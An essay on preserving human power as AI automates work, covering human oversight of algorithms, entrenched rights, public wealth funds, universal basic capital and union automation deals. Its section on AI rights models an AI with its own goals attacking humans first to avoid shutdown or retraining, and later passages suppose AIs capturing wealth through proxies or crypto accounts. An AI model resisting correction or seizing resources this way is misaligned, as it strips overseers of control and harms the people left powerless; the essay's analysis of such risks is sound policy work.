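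The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has reserved a narrower role for humans, that of writing and explaining its papers. AI now makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and the organisers don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work. For the 2027 meeting, the *Call for Papers* requires all authors to be human and to take responsibility for what they submit. One of them must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the paper. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

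STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that everyone may use language models and that the paper remains the main thing under review. A machine may therefore find the theorem, as long as a person understands it and vouches for it. This makes sense for a conference, which exists partly so that people can meet and talk, but a firm that only wants the theorem has no such reason to pay the person.

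### Does the person who signs still decide?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others stressed that officials could overrule the machine, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He thought the policies could also do harm, because an agency can point to its human overseer to justify using bad software, then blame the overseer when the software fails.

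Two later experiments support his doubts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced groups both classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 percent right and the most experienced about 45 percent. At the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with help from an AI. Without the AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI was severely biased towards one group, participants followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

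Other evidence is less discouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. The problem may be deference to confident advice in general. In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consult a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that their decisions changed at first but then drifted back toward old habits. This disappointed the reformers, but it shows that the judges were still deciding. They had their own view of each case, and no manager was timing them.

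Doctors at the American insurer Cigna apparently had much less freedom. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's software flagged claims for tests that did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and that company doctors rejected them in batches without opening the patients' files. They refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system helped it pay doctors faster. If ProPublica was right, the doctors were only signing off on decisions made by whoever wrote the list.

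No one can tell from an approval rate whether this has happened. A reviewer who accepts 98 percent of a machine's recommendations may have checked them all and found the machine nearly always right, or she may have checked nothing. Inspectors could find out by inserting known mistakes and counting how many she catches, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto luggage scans. An oversight law without a test like this is hard to enforce, because the paperwork looks the same whether or not the reviewer checked anything.

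When software is already accurate, even a conscientious reviewer can add more errors than she removes. Suppose the software gets 1 case in 100 wrong. The reviewer catches that mistake half the time, but she also wrongly overrules the software in 2 of the other 99 cases. On average, there are 2.5 errors per hundred cases with her and 1 without her. An agency that cares only about accuracy would prefer that she approve every decision without checking it. The law needs some other reason to keep her. One good reason is that people who lose their homes should be able to argue with someone who has the power to change the outcome. But keeping her for that reason means more mistakes, and the people harmed by them may not think her review is worth it.

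Green would move the human decision earlier. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A city council that can refuse a system or switch it off has more influence than a clerk who approves its output case by case.

### What makes a right last

After the Nazi dictatorship, the drafters of Germany's 1949 constitution put human dignity in its first article and forbade any amendment that would affect that principle. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court used that article, together with the constitution's commitment to a welfare state, to establish a right to the minimum needed for a dignified life. Two years later the court applied this right to asylum seekers. Parliament had not raised their benefits since 1993, although prices had risen by more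 than 30 percent. The judges called the amount plainly insufficient and ordered higher payments at once.

Asylum seekers could not vote, and the law kept many of them from working, so they had almost nothing to withhold to put pressure on the government. This is a very clear case of law protecting people with little leverage. But the court has no police force, and the government chose to obey it. The government also answered to voters, most of whom expected it to obey courts.

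Entrenchment did much less for Black Americans in the South. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny the vote because of race, but southern states did so while it remained in the constitution. In 1903 Jackson Giles, a Black man from Alabama, asked the Supreme Court to order officials to register him and thousands of others. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that if the white population meant to keep Black people from voting, a name on a register would not stop them, and that Giles should look to the political branches for help. Effective help came in 1965, after a mass movement pushed Congress to send federal officials to register voters.

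The political scientist Barry Weingast explained in 1997 why similar legal texts can work in one place and fail in another. He argued that rulers respect limits when enough people would resist a breach, and that a constitution helps those people agree in advance on what to resist. A right is therefore safer when many bodies can enforce it, such as courts, regional governments, opposition parties, newspapers and individuals who can sue. If five bodies could each stop an abuse, and each fails three times in ten independently of the others, an abuse gets past all five about once in 400 attempts. If all five depend on the same donors or the same AI supplier, they may fail together, and having five adds little protection.

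Giving several bodies a say seems to have helped protect Article 22, which the Commission can't change without the agreement of both the national governments and Parliament. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, welcomed the governments' apparent decision to drop the change to the article's structure.

Competition between states, however, pushes them to relax these protections. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* presents the GDPR proposal as part of making Europe more competitive, and the minister who announced the delay to the AI Act gave the same reason. The delay does not repeal the rules, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives another motive for it, which was to let companies have the technical standards before they had to comply. The law that introduced the delay also bans software that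 undresses people in photographs. Still, each country that relaxes a rule makes it more expensive for its neighbours to keep theirs. Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but in 2025 it passed a law that allows most automated decisions as long as companies provide safeguards.

Exceptions can also weaken a right without repealing it. Article 22 lets a lender decide by machine if the applicant explicitly consents. If every lender in town requires that consent, an applicant who refuses can't get a loan. If she consents, she still has the right to have a human review the decision afterwards, but the reviewer might spend only 1.2 seconds on it.

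### Would rights for AI protect people too?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, suggest that AI systems could be enforcers too. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they propose that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. They don't base this proposal on what AI deserves, and companies already have such rights even though people don't think companies have feelings.

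They begin with a world in which AIs have no rights. People may switch AIs off or retrain them at will, so an AI whose goals differ from people's has reason to attack first. Suppose each side gets 3 points if neither attacks and 1 point if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 point each.

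Enforceable contracts would let humans and AIs trade. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 6 for each side, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking is still the better reply to an attack, so peace lasts only while each side expects it. Salib and Goldstein think that just promising to treat AIs well would do less, because the AIs would have little reason to believe the promise. Trade starts small, and each completed deal gives both sides a reason to expect the next. AIs with property would also want reliable courts, and an AI that seized a pensioner's savings would alarm other AIs that have savings.

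The obvious objection is that the AIs would soon own nearly everything, since they work day and night and can copy themselves. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could still give AIs a reason to trade with people. They imagine an AI whose main goal is to find prime numbers and which is short of chips. It might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, so that it could use every chip to search for primes. People might end up with a small share of a vast economy and still be rich, as South Koreans became rich by trading with a much richer United States.

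The proposal works best while people are still useful. South Korea's trading partners could not manufacture more workers, but if anyone can build another robot to look after servers, the pay for that work may fall below what it costs people to live. Peace is then in danger too, because in the example an AI prefers it only if trade with people adds at least 2 to what the AI gets. Once people have too little to offer for that, the AI again does better by attacking, unless other AIs would punish it.

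One possible amendment is to limit how much AIs may own, or to deny property rights to copies. The limit would have to be enforced against the richest parties in the economy, who would also be the largest taxpayers. Even if the AIs supported the courts, courts that enforce property rights protect people in proportion to what they own. A tenant with no savings would get little protection from them, and his pension would depend on taxes that the AIs would have strong reasons to oppose.

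## Can ownership keep people in control?

If labour's share of income falls towards zero, nearly all income will go to whoever owns the machines. One plan is to make everyone an owner, which would also give people without property more benefit from the courts that protect it. The plan is based on entitlement, since shareholders don't have to be clever or useful. Its supporters hope it will secure influence as well as income, because shares usually carry votes.

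### Who owns capital now

Most people would begin with very little. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It is the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. If one person in a village of ten owns everything, the coefficient is 0.9.

In the United States, according to Trammell, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and about 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably well over 0.9, which is worse than the village. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all. The rest owned very different amounts, as these figures for 2023 show:

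| American households, by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares held by households |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If capital earned all income and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The real figure would probably be even higher than 0.75, because poorer people tend to own assets that earn lower returns.

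The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes. A cheap house is a bad stake in automation, because nobody needs it to make chips, robots or electricity, and the very rich won't compete to buy it. The land under it may be worth little, since the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The owner would still save rent, which matters a lot to someone without a wage, but the house would not earn her more as machines multiplied.

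Small investors also can't buy shares in many of the companies that may grow fastest. Outsiders find it hard to value a young company that depends on secret technology, and publishing the details would help its rivals. Large investors can pay experts to examine the company privately, so they will offer more for a share than the public would, and the company has less reason to go public. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. OpenAI and Anthropic are approaching stock-market listings, as Cameron (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, but anyone who has to wait for a listing misses the earlier growth.

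Small differences in returns add up. Over thirty years, money that earns 10 percent a year grows about 17-fold, while money that earns 7 percent grows less than eightfold. Wages used to let people without capital catch up, but they no longer would in a fully automated economy.

### What each scheme gives besides money

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals for sharing the income from capital by how much control they give people over the capital itself. The proposals range from philanthropy, where people depend on whatever the owners choose to give, to direct ownership, where each citizen owns machines and can turn them off.

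| Scheme | What a person gets | Control over the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | She can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies operating in the country |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Payments or services from a state-owned fund | The state also votes as a shareholder, and collects dividends wherever the company moves |
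| Universal basic capital | Income-earning assets of her own | She votes the shares and collects the dividends herself |
| Basic capital with off switches | The same, with a device attached to the machines | She can quickly redirect, stop or even destroy them |

A state fund that owns a tenth of a company and uses its votes may influence managers more than ten million people with a few shares each. But the government of the day controls the fund's votes, so the fund protects citizens from companies much better than from the state. Shares held by individuals protect them better from the state but less well from companies, because someone with a tiny stake has little reason to read the accounts.

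Governments could also give people cash and let them buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons this might not be enough: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may endanger everyone else, and a state may be able to buy and manage assets more cheaply than millions of individuals.

People may well sell the assets they are given. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little or put them into funds that collapsed, and within a few years company managers and a small group of tycoons controlled much of Russian industry. By contrast, when Congress settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971, it gave about 80,000 people shares in new Alaska Native corporations and barred them from selling. The ban was due to end in 1991, but Congress kept it in place unless a corporation's shareholders vote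 to lift it, and Alaska Natives still control the corporations. Basic capital therefore probably needs a ban on selling, which also makes it less like ordinary property and more like a pension.

Trammell and Ho include off switches mainly to show how far control could go. A switch would restore something like the power to strike, with the same weakness, since a company with spare machines would hardly be affected if one owner in a hundred switched hers off. If everyone's switch worked at once, the switches would be an excellent target for hackers or a foreign army.

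### What Alaska and Norway pay

Alaska has one of the two best-known public funds. The state puts at least a quarter of its oil royalties into the fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025. The state constitution protects the money paid in but lets legislators spend what it earns. In 2016 the governor, facing a large deficit, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that residents get a dividend only if legislators approve the money for it.

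The Norwegian government puts all its net income from oil and gas into a fund that invests only abroad. It aims to spend an average of about 3 percent of the fund each year, the return it expects after inflation. The fund holds more than $300,000 for every Norwegian, so this comes to about $9,000 a person each year. Norwegians receive this money as hospitals, schools and lower taxes rather than a cheque, so Trammell and Ho place the fund closer to "universal basic services".

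Norway's sovereign wealth fund shows that a state can own a great deal without controlling much. The fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, but its rules generally prevent it from holding more than 10 percent of the votes in any company. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, but more than three quarters of the votes cast supported it.

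### Public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would have control over the largest AI companies. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on their stock and put the shares in the fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

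A 5 percent payout from the fund's roughly $20,000 of capital per American would give each person just over $1,000 a year. At that rate, an income of $40,000 would require $800,000 per person, so the fund would have to grow nearly fortyfold before people could live on it. Fast-growing companies also prefer to reinvest their profits, so the commission would have to either make them pay dividends or sell some of its own shares every year and gradually lose its votes.

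OpenAI has discussed something much smaller, a 5% stake for the government. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks in July. At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026), the stake would be worth about $125 per American, and paying out 5% of its value each year would give each person about $6. When Stan wrote in June, there was no legal mechanism for such a deal, although the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM.

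The companies have broader plans too. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would hold long-term assets in AI companies and across the wider economy, according to The Decoder. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. If the rate were about 5 percent, more people could open a type of investment account that already exists, and those accounts could hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the paper suggests considering a basic income, public wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that governments could pay for a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising taxes on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's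 *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

Individual accounts come closest to universal basic capital. The United States already has Trump Accounts, which put $1,000 in an index fund for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, calls for accounts holding technology shares for adults. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, complains that other proposals leave the equity with the government and never explain how a citizen would earn a stake or receive any money from it. This criticism is unfair to Sanders, whose bill promises payments, but it applies to the talks about a 5 percent stake.

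A public stake can also reduce the public's control. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. *The State Buys In*, from the newsletter Universal Asset Owners, similarly argues that a company becomes harder to attack and to tax punitively when the public owns part of it. With a 5 percent stake, the government would have little say over the company but a financial reason to go easy on it.

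These plans also cover only a small part of humanity, since a fund for Americans doesn't help a family in Malawi. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines for their underused workers to use, and Trammell expects this to slow or stop once machines don't need workers. Incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country already had.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

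Some pessimists think that people would lose their capital even if they began by owning all of it. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replying to Trammell's essay, predicts that by default the human share will fall to roughly zero. The co-author compares people to the aristocrats who owned most of Europe's land, then the main form of capital, at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats also dominated politics, and industry needed enormous investment, so they should have done very well, but within two centuries they had become minor players.

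Landowners fell behind partly because factories and railways earned far more than farmland, so industrialists who began with one mill overtook dukes. A duke could have sold land to buy shares in every available company, but most of the growth came from companies that did not exist yet, and many of those grew on their own profits and did not need his investment. The same is true of start-ups today, and an index fund leaves most of them out.

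Landlords also knew too little to claim the new wealth as rent. They could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything above his living costs because they knew what a field would yield. But they didn't know what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner kept the profit left after rent. If AI systems run new kinds of business that human investors barely understand, some of the gains may go to the AIs in the same way.

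Even a small leak eventually matters. Suppose that in each round of growth, new wealth dwarfs the old, and existing owners capture all of it except a fraction, *l*. After *n* rounds the original owners hold

(1 − l)ⁿ

of everything. If they lose 1 percent a round, their share halves in about 69 rounds. If they lose 50 percent, they have an eighth left after three. A milder version, in which the economy only doubles each round and 1 percent of the new wealth leaks, takes about 138 rounds to halve their share. The result therefore depends heavily on how long a round lasts. If it takes a generation, 69 rounds is longer than the time since ancient Rome, but if AI shortens it to a year, the original owners lose half their share within a lifetime.

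Britain's history fits this only partly. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest men until about 1880, a century after the first big cotton mills. Much of their later decline came from cheap American grain, which cut farm rents, and from politics. Parliament introduced a new estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8 percent, and had raised that rate to 40 percent by 1919, when most men and many women had the vote. Families who owned land that the new economy needed did much better. The Grosvenors, who own a large part of central London, are still among the richest families in the country. So a fortune can last a very long time if it rests on something scarce that the new economy needs and the government lets the owners keep it.

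The bigger problem with the comparison is that the newcomers were human. When a mill owner overtook a duke, ownership shifted from one person to another, and people still owned everything. Leakage to human founders makes ownership less equal, which is a problem for a plan meant to secure everyone's standing, but humanity as a whole loses ownership only if the newcomers are machines that can own property.

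### Do AIs have to own anything?

AIs can't legally own property at present, and a government could keep it that way. Profits from a business run by AI would then belong to its shareholders, even if they barely understood the business. Keeping this rule answers the leakage argument, but it conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property so that they have a reason to keep the peace.

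The rule would be harder to maintain than to pass. An AI doesn't need a legal title to control money, since it can hold the password to a cryptocurrency account or direct a company through a human owner who does what it asks. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might already allow software to control a company with no human members. And if one country allowed AIs to own companies and attracted the most productive ones, other countries would be under pressure to do the same or to buy from them.

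Even if only people can own companies, owning one is different from running it. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means found that managers controlled 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them. Managers know the business and work on it all day, while most shareholders own small stakes in many companies.

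Founders can also keep control through shares that carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta but has roughly 60 percent of the votes. A public fund that owned half of Meta in ordinary shares would have less than a quarter of the votes. A bill like Sanders's therefore has to specify which kind of share the public gets.

AI could make it harder for owners to oversee managers. Shareholders who meet once a year can't follow a company in which thousands of AI agents make decisions every second, and by the time they vote on a decision, it may be too late to reverse it. Owners could use their own AI systems to inspect the accounts, and a large public fund could afford very good ones. But the fund would then depend on those systems, and possibly on the company that made them. For ownership to give people influence, they need the right to inspect a company, the means to understand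 what they find, and enough votes to replace whoever is in charge.

### Taxing capital that can leave

A basic income needs a steady tax, and so does a wealth fund unless it takes its shares all at once, as Sanders proposes. A fund that held only shares in the AI companies of 2026 might find them losing value as the economy changed, so it would have to keep acquiring stakes in new companies as they appeared.

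Capital is hard to tax because investors can shift it abroad by building their next factory in another country, without moving the existing one. Trammell gives the example of someone with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she reinvests all her returns in the other country and earns 5 percent a year, it takes about a decade before she has twice as much capital there. If she earns 100 percent, as she might in a rapidly growing automated economy, it takes a year or less.

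Today, factories stay where they are partly because they need skilled workers, who don't like to move. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. Governments could agree on a common tax and punish havens. The United States did something like this in 2010, when it threatened a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers. But a haven that attracted most of the world's machines might soon become too rich and powerful to threaten.

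Owners can't move land to avoid a tax, and taxing land doesn't reduce its supply. But no government can collect more from land than the land earns, because otherwise nobody would want to own it. Natural resources bring in only about 5 percent of world income, or more if urban land is included. A land tax could pay for a modest basic income, but it would not stop the owners of other assets from getting richer relative to everyone else.

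Shares have an advantage here, because a citizen who owns part of a company gets her dividend wherever the company builds its factories. This is the best economic argument for giving people capital instead of promising them a tax-funded income. But a dividend from abroad also depends on a foreign government, which can tax it, block it or seize the company.

### Who enforces a share certificate?

A share is a claim that somebody else has to honour. If a company stops paying its small shareholders or issues large numbers of new shares to favoured investors, the small shareholders need a court to stop it, and the court needs officials who will carry out its orders. People who own capital can therefore lose it in much the same way as pensioners can lose their pensions.

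Supporters of ownership can answer that property is harder to take away than welfare payments. The rich rely on the same courts and share registers as everyone else, so a government that seized ordinary people's shares would alarm people with the money and lawyers to resist. The rich don't have the same reason to defend welfare payments, and cutting them may lower their taxes.

Governments have nevertheless taken small savers' assets without touching anyone else's. In 2008 Argentina nationalised its private pension accounts, which held nearly $30 billion, and promised the savers state pensions instead. Two years later Hungary threatened savers' future state pensions to make them hand their private pension funds to the state, and nearly all of them did. Rich investors in both countries kept their shares. The accounts were easy to take because they were in separate schemes set up by law, as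 universal basic capital would probably be. Citizens would be safer if they held the same shares as the rich, on the same register, but then they could also sell them, as many Russians did.

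## Should people convert their present bargaining power into rights and shares?

A bus driver whom software will replace in ten years can still strike this year. She can use that power to win higher pay, or to win something that will keep its value after she is replaced, such as shares in the company. People can therefore pursue skills, rights and ownership together, using their skills to obtain the other two.

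Timing matters because labour is the one productive asset nearly everybody has. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of policies for successive stages of automation, points out that nobody can accumulate brains, while a few people own most of the capital. People who have only their labour to trade for a stake need to do so while it is still in demand.

### Why a promise may not outlast the leverage behind it

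Suppose a bus company offers its drivers an income for life if they accept driverless buses. The managers may be sincere, but once the buses run without drivers, a strike costs the company nothing, and later managers can save money by breaking the promise. Drivers who foresee this may reject an offer that would suit both sides if somebody could enforce it. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem.

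The political scientist Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used it to explain why two states may fight even if they know each other's strength and intentions perfectly. A declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In his model this happens when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, c is what war costs the declining state, and δ is the weight both give to next year compared with this year. Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1 a year, δ is 0.9 and c is 2. If the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 70 to 20 percent, fighting now is worth 5 to it after costs. Peace is worth only 1, even if the rising state hands over everything this year, because it will take everything back next year.

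Workers who expect machines to replace them are in a similar position, though they would strike rather than go to war. A generous payment this year may not be enough to prevent that. Fearon suggests that the stronger side can hand over, or limit, the sources of its future power. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the extension of the vote this way, since it let the poor set taxes themselves. They add that giving the vote to only some of the poor doesn't make a promise of future redistribution more believable if the rich can still outvote them. Workers with one seat on a board of twelve would have the same problem, because the other eleven members could outvote them.

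The owners face a commitment problem too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), describing the work for which Acemoglu and Robinson shared the economics prize, explains that harmful institutions often survive because rulers who would accept compensation for giving up power can't be sure that anyone will keep paying it. The owners of AI companies might likewise refuse to share control because the public can't guarantee that it won't later demand more than half.

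An asset can be worth more than a larger promised income. Suppose the drivers will be able to stop the buses for another five years. The company offers each of them either $20,000 a year for 30 years or shares that pay $12,000 a year. Both are certain for the first five years. After that, the promise survives with probability *s* and the shares with probability *r*. Ignoring interest, the average values over 30 years are:

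- promised income: $100,000 + $500,000 × *s*
- shares: $60,000 + $300,000 × *r*

If *r* is 0.9, the shares are worth $330,000, and the drivers should take them unless they think the promise has more than a 46 percent chance of surviving. But a government that lets the company break its promise may also let it cheat small shareholders. If *r* is only 0.6, the promise is better whenever *s* is above 28 percent. The shares are worth having only if they have some protection besides the drivers' own leverage.

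People can also lose their leverage without ever reaching a point where fighting is worthwhile. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where holding more territory makes a state stronger in the next round. One state can demand slices just small enough that the other would rather give them up than go to war. The weaker state can lose everything this way if a little territory greatly improves the odds of winning; otherwise, the demands stop at a stable division.

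A bus drivers' union could lose its bargaining power by giving up control of scheduling, then route planning, then the training of new drivers. None of these is worth a strike on its own, but the company needs all three to run buses while the drivers are on strike.

### What the screenwriters obtained

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, struck for nearly five months. Its agreement with the studios let them keep using AI but protected writers' credit and pay. According to the guild's *Know Your Rights* page, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, and must tell her if any material it gives her is AI-generated. If she turns an AI script into a usable one, she counts as its first writer, so the studio can't pay her the lower fee for a rewrite.

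A new agreement keeps these rules until May 2030 and requires companies to notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment, but the guild's summary lists no guaranteed sum. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

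These rules protect writers once they are hired, but they don't require studios to hire anyone. The WGA says the industry's contraction has reduced the number of jobs, though it doesn't blame AI. The lost work strained the guild's health fund, and the companies agreed to add $280 million over the new contract. In return, the guild accepted a higher earnings threshold for coverage, which will be $53,773 from July 2027. A writer who earns $50,000 would have qualified under the old formula but won't under the new one, unless she can draw on credits from better years. The agreement doesn't cover novelists and translators, whose work AI companies also want.

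### Sixty-six years of container royalties

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts got stronger rules. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), shut the container ports for three days in October 2024 and reached an agreement on automation the following January. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, which covers 24,000 workers, raises pay by 62 percent over six years and runs to September 2030.

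The contract, published by the employers' alliance USMX, forbids fully automated terminals and remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. It also bars employers from using automation, AI or quantum computing for clerical work. They may introduce other technology once they agree on staffing with the union or an arbitrator settles the dispute. An employer that breaks the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day, and the union may strike if the employer won't acknowledge the violation.

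Employers can still automate part of the work. They may use remote-controlled yard cranes to stack containers, but each new crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that at one New Jersey terminal, workers lift and place containers using a video feed, and an employer can assign one worker several cranes.

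The dockworkers' contract was once much weaker. In Railway Age's *Rail-Mounted Gantry Cranes at Center of Port Labor Talks Impasse*, union leader Daggett recalls that in the early 2000s employers only had to give 120 days' notice of new equipment and could then do more or less what they liked. The writers' new right to notice and a discussion is similarly weak. The dockworkers could get a better clause because they could still close the ports, and the writers will need comparable leverage in 2030 to improve theirs.

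The dockworkers also have something close to a stake in automation. As shipping containers began to replace cargo loaded by hand, their union won a royalty in 1960 on every ton of containerised cargo that its members had not packed or unpacked. It won further royalties in 1971 and 1977. The money now tops up wages and pays for health care.

So a group of workers can be paid for decades for work they no longer do. But those three royalties are at most $1 a ton each, and a dollar buys about a tenth of what it did in 1960. Even this well-established claim needed new bargaining to keep its value. According to Labor Notes, employers had set a tonnage limit and were keeping half of the royalties above it until the latest negotiations restored full payment.

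The royalties go to people who still work on the docks, and the people the port would otherwise have hired get nothing from the deal. New York's port had more than 30,000 dockworkers in the 1950s and has a few thousand now.

The separate union for West Coast dockworkers conceded more. The employers' association there, PMA (2019), says that a 2008 agreement recognised its members' right to automate and led to two automated terminals in southern California. In a video described by S&P Global, the union side claims that automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach eliminated some 600 jobs. But according to employers' figures in S&P Global (2023), the number of dockworkers there rose from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022. Both could be true, because trade boomed during the pandemic and the employers' count includes anyone paid for even one hour.

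Shares can turn out much worse than royalties. In 1994 the pilots, machinists and salaried staff of United Airlines accepted $4.9 billion in pay cuts and other concessions in exchange for 55 percent of the company. United filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and the shares became worthless while many of the same employees were losing their jobs. A fund holding shares in many companies would have protected them better.

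Most people can't make deals like these, because only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes giving workers portable benefits that they could spend on joining a union or another accredited organisation. That would help unorganised workers whose labour is still needed, but it would do little for an illustrator whose clients have already switched to software.

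### Four guarantees with a common weakness

A cautious citizen might want several protections at once, such as a job reserved for humans, a legal right to a basic income, a portfolio of shares and a vote. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 30 percent chance of failing during her lifetime. If the failures are independent, like those of the five bodies that could each stop an abuse of rights, all four fail only about 0.8 percent of the time. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance of some event that would defeat all four at once. For each to fail 30 percent of the time overall, it must fail 12.5 percent of the time when that event doesn't happen. The chance of losing everything is then

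0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴ ≈ 0.2002

or about 20 percent, although each guarantee taken alone looks exactly as safe as before. A fifth guarantee of the same quality barely helps:

| Chance of an event that defeats every guarantee | All four fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The most likely event of this kind is that the people who control AI stop needing everyone else, and so can ignore courts, shareholders' meetings or elections. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes such a future, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk (unlikely but very damaging). Nobody knows how probable this is, and the 20 percent above is not an estimate.

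The table suggests that less effort should go into a fifth guarantee and more into making the common cause less likely, for instance by not letting courts, police and army share one AI supplier. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* recommends that everyone own a piece of AI and that countries strengthen democracy before AGI arrives. The second recommendation matters more if ownership can't survive without strong democracy.

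### Human abilities as a bridge

Skills are still worth cultivating even if machines will eventually match all of them. People need wages to save and buy shares, and they need to be useful to bargain for anything else. Staying useful longer gives them more time to get terms that will last.

The kind of AI that companies build affects how long people keep their bargaining power. The Hamilton Project (2026) distinguishes technologies that make workers more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, level expertise or create new tasks. It argues that only new tasks are unambiguously good for workers, because they call for expertise that nobody had before. Levelling expertise has more mixed effects. Inventory systems, for example, opened warehouse work to more people but lowered its pay. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine also treat people's abilities as a first stage.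 They want AI that augments people in the short term and, in the long term, AI that answers to individual users, with everyone having some control in the AI economy.

People also need skill to enforce the deals they make. The dockworkers' contract lets a few clerks at each terminal see who has changed the records in its software, though they mostly can't change anything themselves. If something looks wrong, the union can demand an independent audit. This works only as long as the clerks know the job well enough to notice a problem, and people who hand a task to software can lose that knowledge.

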